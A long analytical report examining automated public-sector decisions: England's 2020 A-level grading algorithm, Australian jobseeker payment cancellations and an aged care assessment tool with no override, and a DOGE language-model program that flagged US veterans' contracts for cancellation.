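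The House of Commons Education Committee also raised concerns in *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020), published on 11 July, a month before the results. Its chair, Halfon, described them in *The unconscious bias of standardised grades means that not all pupils will get the grades they deserve* as significant concerns about the fairness, transparency and accessibility of the arrangements. The committee had heard that teachers were more likely to underestimate high-achieving pupils from poor families, which could affect the pupils' ranking as well as their grades.

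Tim Oates of Cambridge Assessment, which ran one of the exam boards, sent the most specific warning on 31 July. Depending on the model used, his team had identified between 400 and 4,000 high-performing pupils whom Ofqual's approach would disadvantage. He suggested giving their names to universities so that admissions staff could treat them more sensitively. The department passed this on to Ofqual, and they left the problem to the appeals process.

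But the direction had allowed appeals only over mistakes in the data or the process, and there were none in Leah's case. The department and Ofqual discussed widening the grounds, for example to let pupils rely on their mock exam marks, but had not settled this by the time the results came out.

The head of a school trust later told the Covid inquiry that Williamson had responded to concerns by saying it was "too late to do anything", as reported in EdCentral's *'It's too late to do anything'*. MacNamara disagreed, pointing out that the government had the results well in advance and could have moved results day. She also thought the department might not have understood the model, which Ofqual had shared late, possibly to protect its independence.

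### Results and withdrawal

The model lowered nearly 40% of teachers' proposed A-level grades, according to Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests*. Most of these fell by a single grade, since 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's. Some results looked absurd. The Cambridge exam board told the government that one pupil had received a D in maths and an A in the more advanced further maths course.

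Scotland had used a similar process and reversed it on 11 August. Williamson insisted on 15 August that England would not follow. That day Ofqual published guidance on using mock exams in appeals and withdrew it within hours. The government dropped the model within two days.

The algorithm largely did what Williamson's direction had asked, although Johnson later told the Covid inquiry that it had not worked, the BBC reported. The share of A-level grades at A or A* was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019, which was more than the usual annual change but close to the "similar profile" Williamson had requested. Part of the increase came from small classes, where teachers' grades counted for more.

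Ofqual's leaders made much the same point to the Education Committee after the withdrawal. Camden writes in *Ofqual and the exams fiasco* that their evidence shifted the blame back onto ministers. It is fair to blame ministers for the goal, but Ofqual chose how to meet it and had itself described the main risks in March.

### The cost of using teachers' grades

The return to teachers' grades solved Leah's problem but brought back the grade inflation that the model was designed to prevent. On teachers' grades alone, the share of A-level grades at A* would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9% in 2020. Stacey (2020) reported on Ofqual's behalf, in *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP*, that the final share of grades at A or A* was 13 percentage points above 2019. With about 718,000 A-level entries, the difference between 13 points and 2.4 points is roughly 76,000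 extra grades at A or A*.

Nobody can say which pupils would have earned those grades in an exam. Some pupils lost out because their teachers had followed the instructions strictly and they had to compete with pupils whose teachers had not. Pupils in other years also lost out when employers compared their grades with those from 2020. The change does not seem to have harmed poorer pupils as a group. Ofqual later found that the final grades were fair to them, according to Education Business' *Students from poorer families not disadvantaged by summer 2020 grades* (2021).

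The inflation also carried over into the plans for 2021. In December 2020 Ofqual said it expected the 2021 results to be very similar to those of 2020, so pupils would need to know less than in 2019 to get the same grade. The government then cancelled exams again and planned to use teachers' grades without any statistical adjustment. The Royal Statistical Society warned in *RSS calls for more clarity on 2021 exam grade plans* (2021) that this put quality control at risk.

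### Could any model have done the job?

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) draws lessons from the models used in all four countries of the UK, but it does not explain how governments decided to use them. The regulator had said in *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models designed for awarding 2020 exam results* that it would not evaluate policy decisions about the best way to award grades without exams. It also worried that the backlash would make public bodies less willing to use models at all.

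One argument that no model could have done the job acceptably is that no combination of rankings, GCSE results and other people's grades can replace an exam, which shows what a pupil can do on the day. A better model might have made fewer mistakes, but some pupils would still have missed out on a grade in an exam they never sat, partly because of how strangers had performed in earlier years.

The direction made this worse because it limited the total number of high grades. Bringing A*s back down to their 2019 share meant removing at least 45% of those teachers had given. A panel of experienced examiners would have had to remove just as many, so this was more a problem with the goal than with automation.

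Appeals offer some support for the view that the model could have been made acceptable. Even the highest estimate from Oates's team was 4,000 of the roughly 275,000 pupils due to receive A-level grades. The team had found these pupils before results day, and there were few enough for people to review individually. A review that considered a pupil's own work could have given Leah her A*. Reviewing every lowered grade would have been much harder, because the model had lowered well over 250,000. Most appeals would have relied on mock exams and teachers' opinions, which varied between schools in the same way as the original grades.

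With a more generous goal, the boards would have lowered fewer grades. Ofqual's plans for 2021 show that the authorities could accept higher grades nationally when they wanted to. But Leah also needed someone to look at her case. A more generous goal alone might not have helped her, because the boards would still have used her school's past results to decide how many A*s it could have.

Together, the two remedies would probably have prevented the worst injustices while keeping some consistency between schools, but they would have caused moderate grade inflation and would not have satisfied every pupil whose grade went down. Ofqual's leaving certificate would have avoided calculated grades and left universities and employers to judge how far to trust each teacher. It might only have moved the unfairness into admissions, where it would have been harder to see, but the certificate was not among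 ministers' main options when they chose the model.

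## Jobseeker penalties and aged care assessments in Australia after Robodebt

In England, officials could not raise a pupil's grade on the grounds that the model had misjudged that pupil. Two Australian systems have had a similar problem since Robodebt. One cancelled unemployment payments, and the other decides how much help older people can get at home. In 2022 parliament gave officials discretion over the payments, but the agencies kept using software that did not allow for it. The aged care software had an override function, but the government barred assessors from using it to change anyone's level of ongoing home care.

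### Penalties for jobseekers

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, penalises people on unemployment benefits who fail to meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for a set number of jobs or attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy. Services Australia, formerly the Department of Human Services, pays and cancels the benefits.

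The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how the penalties build up. A jobseeker who misses an obligation without a valid reason may get a demerit. After several demerits, the jobseeker enters the "Penalty Zone" if two separate checks find them capable of meeting the requirements. The first failure in this zone costs them one week's payment, and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again. In 2025 most recipients got between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, already well below an estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult.

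At the third failure, an official at Services Australia considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded none, the computer immediately cancelled the payment. Until April 2022 this matched the law, under which the government "must" impose the penalty in those circumstances. Another provision allowed DEWR's secretary, the head of the department, to use computer programs to make social security decisions, and treated those decisions as the secretary's own. Once an official had rejected the excuse, no further judgement was needed, so it was reasonable to automate the last step.

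### One word in the Act

In April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may". According to the government's explanatory memorandum, officials could now choose not to cancel a payment if the penalty would have no practical effect or was "otherwise not the appropriate response to the person's failure". One example was someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. An official who rejected an excuse therefore still had to decide whether cancelling the payment was the right response in that person's circumstances.

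Nobody changed the software, so when officials recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the computer still cancelled the payment. The Ombudsman found that the officials had not considered the second question either. Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people lost their payments this way, and the Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. A further 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically after DEWR's secretary ordered a pause, because the pause did not at first cover a related section of the Act.

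The program did what DEWR had wanted in 2018, so it had no bug in the ordinary sense. But DEWR did not realise that it now needed to decide again whether to automate the last step. Its legal authority to use a computer did not excuse it from exercising the discretion.

Workload cannot explain the omission, although it partly explains Robodebt. The 964 cancellations average about 36 a month nationwide, and an official had already looked at each case to consider the excuse. Asking one more question would have added very little work. Nobody can say how many of the 964 would have kept their payments, because officials did not make that judgement at the time.

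### How the gap went unnoticed

DEWR had instructed its lawyers to draft the amendment. It told the Ombudsman that the intention was "to better reflect existing practice and procedures". One practice it wanted to support was restoring a payment immediately when an official accepted an excuse shortly after the cancellation. The bill contained a broad power, although a narrow one would have been enough for that.

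DEWR's policy staff knew that the computer cancelled payments automatically and assumed that the department's lawyers knew this too. The lawyers knew what the new wording implied and assumed that the policy staff also understood it. According to DEWR, its lawyers did not consider the effect on automated cancellations, and the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

Services Australia came closest to finding the problem. In April 2021, after reading a draft of the bill, it asked DEWR what effect removing "must" would have and wrote that it was "critically important" to meet. They met on 27 April. DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing policies and processes, not change them, and that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had reached that view, and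 no sign that it raised the matter again. The government introduced the bill a month later.

Services Australia had asked about the effect of the wording, and DEWR answered by describing what it intended. In 2015, one department's false assurance had eased another's concerns about Robodebt. There is no evidence that anyone lied in 2021, but a sincere assurance had the same effect. The Ombudsman also blamed haste, because the wording was a small part of a large bill.

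The agencies' later checks were unlikely to catch the mistake. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, and the Ombudsman was not satisfied that anyone tested it against the law. Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in legislation, but its staff believed the automatic cancellations did. This kind of check finds departures from the accepted procedure, but in this case the procedure itself was wrong.

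As another safeguard, the same Act required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules for digital employment services on matters including natural justice, bias and privacy, but it set no deadline. The department drafted the framework and consulted on it during 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt Royal Commission reported, the secretary postponed it so that it would be consistent with the government's promised legal framework for automated decisions. The Ombudsman thought the secretary should have made the rules and revised them later if necessary. The secretary had still not made them in August 2025, more than three years after parliament required them.

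### Ten months to a pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter noticed that the cancellations might be unlawful. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July and told the Ombudsman's office in late November.

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk, but thought it knew enough to stop by March 2024. By continuing, DEWR appeared to have left jobseekers to bear the risk that the advice was right. Continuing risked much greater harm than pausing. If the cancellations were lawful, a pause would have meant that DEWR paid benefits for a few months to a few dozen people a month who were not entitled to them, whereas continuing with unlawful cancellations would take income from people already below the poverty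 line.

The system had other faults besides the missing discretion. In April 2020 DEWR's IT staff found an error that kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long, so the department had reason to be careful with the system a year before it drafted the amendment. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte finished a wider review. Deloitte could not give any assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions, and found that the program's logic did not match the policy or the law.

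The Ombudsman recommended that DEWR not resume the cancellations until its systems and procedures complied with the law. It also recommended annual training on how to exercise discretion, and a guide, given to staff whenever they start drafting legislation, that states who must check the effect on automated systems. DEWR accepted all the recommendations in its *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025). The Ombudsman left three questions for a second report: whether the whole process leading to a cancellation was fair, what part private employment service companies played in it, and whether the agencies were doing enough for the people they had harmed.

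### From an interview to a level of care

In 2021, another royal commission recommended that the Australian government replace its programs for aged care at home and adopt a single process for assessing what people need. The health department developed the Integrated Assessment Tool for this purpose. Since 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act and the Support at Home program began, the tool's algorithm has determined how much funding a person gets for ongoing care at home.

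Much of what outsiders know about the preparations comes from documents the department released under freedom of information law. They include an email by a senior official, Blackwood (2025), in *Dot points on override*, as well as guidance, talking points and a consultants' review. Officials gave further details to a Senate committee, as reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Together these sources describe the following process:

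1. An assessor interviews the older person, which can take up to three hours if the person's needs are complex. Assessors conduct about 24% of assessments by telephone.
2. The assessor enters the answers in the tool. Depending on the person, this may involve one or more of 11 clinically validated tests, for example of mobility or memory.
3. The algorithm first uses the answers to determine what the person is able to do.
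4. It then takes account of how far the help the person already has meets those needs.
5. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and similar help. The adjustment uses regression equations, with weights estimated from data.
6. The result is a numbered Support at Home level, a place in a separate program for home support, or a finding that the person is not eligible for ongoing help.
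7. An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to make the decision, confirms that the answers describe the person accurately and approves the result.

A separate algorithm assigns each person a priority for Support at Home. Assessors can also write free-text notes, which they later use to draw up a support plan, but these notes are not an input to the algorithm.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm. That is accurate in that the same answers always produce the same level. But the tool's last layer is statistical, and its equations do not appear in the Aged Care Rules 2025, the regulations that set out the criteria for each level. As a result, in October 2025 a person could not work out from the law which level they should get.

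In an invented example, Alan and Bill are both 80 and live alone. They give identical answers about washing, cooking and walking, and the algorithm puts them both on level 4. But Bill has a disease that will probably leave him unable to walk within months. Suppose no question captures how fast he is getting worse. The assessor, who has nursed people with the disease, records the decline in the notes. The notes cannot affect his level, and the delegate is not allowed to raise it to 5.

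Bill can ask for a new assessment when he gets worse. But in October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

Julia Atkinson, a health department official, told the committee that delegates provided "a point of check and balance within the assessment". She said their decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers represent the person accurately. On her account, people use a lot of judgement in choosing the answers, but the final step of setting the level is fully automated. A delegate approves the result but can judge only what went into the calculation.

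### The trial and the actuaries

The department began prototyping the tool in 2020. In 2022 it held a small trial, overseen by Flinders University, in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people. The assessors could override the tool's result.

A much larger trial followed between April and July 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments of real people. The department mainly wanted data to refine the classification system. It then hired the actuarial firm Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough.

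Taylor Fry's review, released with Blackwood's email, limits what can be concluded from the trial. The firm examined the data but not the model the department was building from them. It mainly considered whether the data could support a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without determining the funding. It thought such systems should run for a period without affecting anyone's money. The review's scope did not include whether the algorithm would work well enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker".

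The firm understood that the department would test the model substantially before using it, and that the results would help determine how far people would still make the final decisions. It considered the possibility of a human decision-maker important to its opinion, and urged the department not to rely on that opinion alone. It noted as a weakness that assessors seldom used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were.

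### A decision in the budget

Greg Pugh, a senior health department official, told the Senate committee that the government had decided to use an algorithm through its normal deliberations on the 2024–25 budget. That budget came out in May 2024, less than a year after the trial ended. The committee also heard that the decision to remove the override came in the lead-up to the same budget, and Pugh said it was "made by government". The Medical Republic reports that he could not say when officials first briefed the government on using an algorithm.

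These answers identify the occasion of the decision but not who made it or what ministers knew. Ministers may have received a paper with three costed options: an algorithm with an override, an algorithm without one, and stricter guidance for human assessors. Or they may have received a single package with the override already removed. Because budget deliberations are confidential, it is impossible to tell whether anyone showed ministers Taylor Fry's caveat.

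Assessors had been told that they could apply their clinical judgement to the algorithm's results, according to HelloCare (2026). Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, considered the final version a betrayal of what the group had intended. According to the Aged Care Guide, it also emerged at a Senate hearing that the department had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before it removed the override.

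### The last two weeks

On 14 October 2025, 18 days before the launch, Blackwood sent Pugh her dot points on the override. She wrote that delegates would decide people's levels but had to follow "criteria, methods or procedures prescribed by the rules". The department blacked out much of the later correspondence under exemptions for legal advice and internal deliberation.

The remaining text shows that officials were still discussing the matter a few days later. They exchanged a list of example scenarios, and one official wrote on 19 October that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". They may have been looking for a lawful way to allow exceptions, but the surrounding text is missing.

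The same official also considered the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendation on opening algorithms to independent experts. The official wrote that such scrutiny would be possible because the algorithm was "not a black box model". The department published no information about the algorithm until almost a year later.

On 31 October, the day before the launch, the department planned to issue a new edition of the manual for assessors. It allowed them to override the tool's result only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. They were not to use an override to move someone between levels of ongoing home support, such as from level 3 to level 4. Officials prepared to phone the assessment organisations that day and tell them that the manual had "clarified" when assessors could override the algorithm. They also prepared an answer to a question that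 began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

The override function remained in the software at launch, although the department said aged care assessors had no legal power to use it. If an assessor did use it, the system would prompt them for a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessor's employer as part of contract management. In the jobseeker system, by contrast, the law gave officials a discretion that the software did not accommodate.

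The department argued that the Rules prescribe the criteria for each level, so a delegate who approves a different level breaks the Rules. Senator Paul Scarr, who sits on the committee that scrutinises such rules, objected that the Rules never mention overriding. He said in *Senate Speech* (Scarr, 2026) that nothing put before the committee had suggested that guidelines would forbid overriding.

Both may be right. Rules that specify exactly who belongs at each level exclude exceptions, even if they never mention an "override". But a member of parliament reading them would have had to infer this. According to Blackwood's summary, the Act left the criteria, methods and procedures to the Rules, which the government writes. The lack of an override may therefore have resulted more from how the government chose to draft the Rules than from a legal obstacle that officials discovered in October.

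### The case for a fixed result

The department had a serious argument for limiting discretion. Pugh told the Senate committee that under the old system, people with similar clinical needs often received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20% to 25% of the old home care packages at level 4, the highest level, but the share reached 60% in some parts of the country. He also said some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds.

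Differences in age and health could explain some of that variation, but probably not all. If money is limited, a generous assessor who moves one client up a level leaves less for people who have strict assessors or are still waiting. Articulate people and those with determined relatives might also be better at getting an exception, whereas an algorithm at least applies the same formula to everyone.

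The unspent money is weaker evidence, because some people may have had more funding than they needed, while others may not have found a worker to provide the care. The spread in level 4 approvals does not show which assessors were right. If the strict assessors approved too few people, making all assessors follow their standard would produce consistent decisions but leave many people without enough care.

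The algorithm also cannot remove all the differences between assessors, because they still choose the answers. Pugh himself said the tool was "only as strong as the information entered into it". One assessor may record that a woman can shower alone, while another records that she needs someone nearby. A rule against changing the result may tempt assessors who think the result is wrong to go back and change an answer, which would be much harder to detect than an override with a written reason.

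The department could have taken a less drastic approach by using the algorithm's level as the default, requiring reasons for every departure, and investigating assessors or regions with unusually many. The software already asked for reasons, and the department already planned to monitor the function. This approach would have allowed some inconsistency and cost some money, but it would also have produced a record of cases where trained people thought the algorithm was wrong, which the department could have used to improve it. At the Senate hearing, officials could not say how often delegates had challenged a result.

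### What the trials tested

Critics say the department never trialled the algorithm, while the department points to data from more than 22,000 assessments. They mean different things by a trial. The department tried out the questions in 2023 and used the answers to build its classification system. This did not test whether the finished algorithm assigns the right levels when nobody can correct them.

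Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which the department says it used to improve the algorithm. It could still have asked some of those assessors to choose a level before seeing the algorithm's, then counted the disagreements and had experts examine them. The talking points for the launch cite the 22,000 assessments as the reason to trust the results, but they don't mention a comparison of this kind.

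In Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, critics argue that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. However, if a program adds up several scores whose errors are unrelated, some of the errors cancel out. They are more likely to accumulate if one wrong answer sends a person down the wrong branch of the rules, or if all the tests miss the same thing. The critics' stronger point is that no studies have examined how well these assessments predict the services people go on to need.

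Complaints and reviews provide only rough evidence. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Its members know many clients well, but they also earn more when clients have more funding. Officials confirmed that the department received 989 requests for review in the first five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25, as the opposition politician David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI* points out. Even so, if assessors were working at the previous year's pace, only a little over 1% of assessments led to a request. Frail people have 28 days to ask for a review, so many with good grounds may not have asked.

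The share of reviews that changed a decision depends on the date and the way of counting. At the Senate hearing, officials said that 24 of 181 completed reviews, or 13%, had led to a different decision. The Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while people had withdrawn 215 requests and another 102 requests had no legal standing. The decisions changed or set aside make up 24% of all these requests, but 59% of those that reviewers decided. As with Michigan's fraud appeals, neither percentage is an error rate for the algorithm. A reviewer presumably has to apply the same Rules, so a review would help someone whose assessor had entered a wrong answer, but not Bill, whose answers were all correct.

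### The Ombudsman's 2026 report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026 and published its report on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the tool unreasonably. Assessors had no authority to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how their answers led to a result.

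The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was to give people affected by automated decisions a way to seek review and a plain-language explanation, and to publish the business rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions. The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more. The official who had written the opposite a year earlier could also be right, because only people inside the department could inspect the equations.

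The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, shortly before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but did not yet know whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

The department's response to the report relied on the 2023 trial and the 200,000 later assessments. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. But the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. There is therefore still no proof that the algorithm systematically gives people too little care, as the Greens and others claim, or that it allocates funding according to need, as the department claims.

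The case for an override depends only partly on the error rate. Even a very accurate algorithm will misjudge some people out of hundreds of thousands, and someone needs the power to correct those results. The error rate matters more for deciding who should have that power. A small specialist team could handle rare mistakes, but if mistakes are common, sending each one to that team would create another queue, and it would make more sense to let the delegates who already handle every case correct them.

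The Ombudsman recommended that Parliament change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision if an assessment result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

### The bill and the government's alternative

The Senate had already passed an override bill on 2 July 2026, sponsored jointly by the Greens, the Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock (Australian Greens, *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. An override that mainly raises people's levels would cost money and would not correct the overgenerous assessments that Pugh had described.

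Labor, the governing party, opposed the bill, which must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, to become law. As the Senate voted, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised that the government would devise its own form of human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee that a person would review a disputed result. In late October, the Ombudsman found that the law still gave assessors no power to replace a result.

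The government expects reviews for exceptional circumstances to become available in January 2027, about 14 months after it barred assessors from changing the tool's results. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets levels of care and priorities, and plans to publish the report and present it to parliament in the first half of 2027.

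## A language model reviewing US veterans' contracts

On 18 March 2025, the software engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a program that used a language model to pick out contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. It was his second day at the department, where he worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that President Donald Trump had set up in January and that Elon Musk led at the time. The program labelled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE", meaning that they could be cancelled.

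No formal inquiry has examined this tool. ProPublica (2025), an American investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts from a source. The other evidence is Lavingia's interviews, the department's statements, politicians' letters and some released emails. Journalists cannot compel officials to hand over documents, so much less is known about who made each decision than in the Robodebt case.

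The tool reviewed contracts rather than people, so it affected people only indirectly. The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and contractors do much of the work that supports treatment, such as maintaining equipment. A patient who loses a service because the VA cancelled a contract gets no letter about it and has no decision to appeal.

### Thirty days

In late February 2025, before the tool existed, VA Secretary Doug Collins announced the cancellation of about 875 contracts that he called wasteful. The department halted the plan a day later and, after another week of review, cut the list to 585, according to Military Times' *After review, VA scales back plans for contract cancellations* (2025). It dropped about a third of the cancellations either because staff found mistakes or because publicity had made some of the cuts too awkward.

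The department said career staff had judged these contracts by how closely they supported veterans, and had usually cancelled services the VA could perform itself. Staff responsible for a contract could stop its cancellation, according to Audacy's *VA set to cancel $1.8B in non-mission critical or duplicative contracts*. Employees told ProPublica the process was more rushed than this. One remembered having a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the defence to 255 characters.

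Meanwhile, Trump's order of 26 February, *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025), had required each agency head to review contracts within 30 days, in consultation with the agency's DOGE team leader, and to end or change them where appropriate. It did not mention AI or specify how many contracts to cancel. Collins had considerable discretion, because he could decide which spending was critical and exempt contracts in writing after consulting the DOGE team leader and the White House budget director.

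Lavingia started work with 11 days left. He told ProPublica that nobody could review 90,000 contracts in that time "unless you write some code. But even then it's not really possible."

### The first 10,000 characters

Lavingia used AI to help write the program, which worked as follows:

1. It took the first 10,000 characters of a contract, or about 2,500 words, and ignored the rest.
2. It sent this text to one of OpenAI's models with a request for basic facts, such as the supplier, the purpose and the total value.
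3. It sent the same text again with a long list of criteria, and the model returned a label and a reason.
4. Lavingia put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and passed it to VA employees.

Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints ProPublica's analysis with the text of the instructions given to the model. The instructions classify contracts by how far the work is from patient care. Level 0 is direct care, such as a bedside nurse, and level 1 is "necessary consultants" whose work the VA's own staff could not do. Under these instructions, the VA should keep contracts at both levels, while anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" is "munchable", as is any service that VA employees could easily take over.

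ProPublica found that these last two criteria had the most influence. Nearly every reason the model gave included some form of the phrase "direct patient care", and about a third included the claim that staff could do the work. The criteria closely resemble those the department had announced two weeks earlier, so Lavingia may have been putting existing policy into a prompt. But that policy was still imprecise. In *Letter to VA Secretary Collins Regarding Contract Cancellations* (2025), which Representative Julia Brownley's office published, members of Congress had asked the department what it meant by "mission critical".

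The results contained some glaring mistakes. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Those values add up to about $37 billion, more than half of the $67 billion total for all VA contracts given in the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025). Adding up one column would have exposed the error. The correct values were in a public database, and Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the figures.

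The model extracted none of the basic facts about one contract but still labelled it munchable, treating it as a contract for administrative services. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model also flagged several contracts for internet service.

### What officials did with the list

Lavingia told ProPublica that the VA cancelled nothing "without human review", and that he would never recommend running his code and following its output. ProPublica quotes the department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, as saying that the reviewers included the career experts responsible for each contract, as well as senior leaders and contracting officials. But many VA employees said they could not see who had made the final decision on a given contract. The complaints about short deadlines and the 255-character limit predate the tool, so they do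 not show how well people checked its list.

By June 2025 ProPublica had identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene sequencer used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for blood analysis for a research project. Democratic staff of a Senate committee counted 655 cancellations of all kinds between 20 January and 30 May. A random selection of 655 from the VA's roughly 76,000 contracts would include about 17 from a list of 2,000, so two dozen matches are weak evidence that the list influenced the cancellations. The true overlap may be much larger, because ProPublica reported only a minimum and the VA had not given Congress a complete and accurate list of cancellations.

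The department announced the 585 cancellations, its best-known figure, two weeks before Lavingia wrote the program, so that figure does not measure the tool's effect either.

### Who could have refused

Collins had the clearest power to refuse. Trump's order made him responsible for the review, and he could have rejected the list or had his staff choose the contracts another way. Lavingia later wrote that DOGE had no real authority at the VA and that agency heads made the real decisions while letting DOGE be the "fall guy", according to Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025). Lavingia had an interest in saying so, but the order supports him on this point.

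Emails published by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, show that the VA also had a chief AI officer, Charles Worthington, and an AI Governance Council to oversee its use of AI. In April Worthington summed up new federal policy as "aggressive in seizing AI opportunity", with safeguards for the most sensitive areas, such as health care and decisions on benefits. A review of contracts might not have seemed to fall under either, even if the contracts kept hospital equipment working.

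Worthington testified in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs hearing *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that every approved AI system must meet security and privacy standards, and that the department reviews each use of AI. Lavingia was analysing contracts within a week of his arrival, which left little time for such a review. He also wrote that he never got approval to deploy any software that would improve people's lives. His contract program may have escaped the checks that stopped his other projects because it only produced a list for colleagues.

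It is not clear who asked for the tool or approved its use. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) reports that the leaked documents included a memo on how to automate the selection of contracts. But Lavingia told Ulmer, a Reuters journalist, that his instructions usually came by phone or in Signal chats that typically auto-deleted within a day. He told Michigan Public (2025) that DOGE's attitude was "ask for forgiveness, not permission". Musk allowed him to publish the code, but that does not show that Musk approved its use on the VA's contracts.

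In June 2025 two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, asked the VA's inspector general to look into the contract review. In their letter, published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025), they asked what instructions Lavingia had received, whether anyone had approved the code and how far career experts had taken part in the decisions. No report answering these questions appears to be public.

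### Another way to meet the deadline

The Department of Homeland Security carried out the same order differently. Each part of the department reviewed its own contracts, more than 17,000 in all, according to *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Staff sorted them into "mission critical", "mission essential" and "other", and recommended what to do with each. The deputy secretary's office had to approve every termination.

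The second category covered contracts whose loss would affect critical functions or the work that enables them. A hospital's internet service would fit easily. The VA's instructions had no such category and made distance from the patient a reason to cancel.

GAO did not assess whether Homeland Security's staff had sorted the contracts well, and the VA had four or five times as many contracts. But the VA had nearly 500,000 employees, some of whom were already responsible for these contracts. If 1,000 of them had shared the work, each would have had about 90 contracts, or four every working day. The review would have been fairly shallow, but the reviewers would have known what the contracts were for. Collins could also have exempted whole classes of contract and spent the time on the rest. There is no public evidence that the VA compared either option with using a language model.

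### What a stronger model would fix

Some of the tool's faults came from the model and others from the task Lavingia gave it. Imagining a system with no bugs can separate the two. Here, that would be a model that could read whole contracts, made no mistakes and followed its instructions exactly.

| Fault | Would a stronger model cure it? |
|---|---|
| The model saw only the opening pages | Yes. Lavingia blamed the older model the VA had under contract, and newer ones could already take more than 50 times as much text |
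| It misread contract values | Yes, though looking them up in the public database would have been simpler |
| It flagged audit and compliance contracts despite instructions to spare them | Yes |
| It flagged a contract it knew nothing about | Probably, but the instructions should also have provided a label for "cannot tell" |
| Nobody had defined "necessary", "critical" or a "layer" of distance from care | No |
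| The contracts did not show whether VA staff could take over the work | No, unless it also had staffing records |
| The instructions listed useful services for cancellation | No. It would find more of them |

The last fault was in the model's instructions, although it is easy to mistake for a technical error. Lavingia's list of munchable services included research services and "case abstracts, casefinding, follow-up services". The latter are the routine tasks of a cancer registry, where hospitals record patients' tumours and treatment. ProPublica reports that hospital staff had warned in emails about cancelled registry contracts, one of which DOGE had marked "for immediate termination". It is unclear whether the tool flagged that contract, but its instructions would have led it to do so.

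Better information would help determine who could take over the work. Lavingia acknowledged that a hiring freeze prevented the VA from bringing in people to do it, which would not appear in any contract. With staffing records, a model could estimate how many employees were free. Someone would still have to decide whether those employees should do the work, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies governments' use of AI, told ProPublica that doing it in-house could draw staff away from patients.

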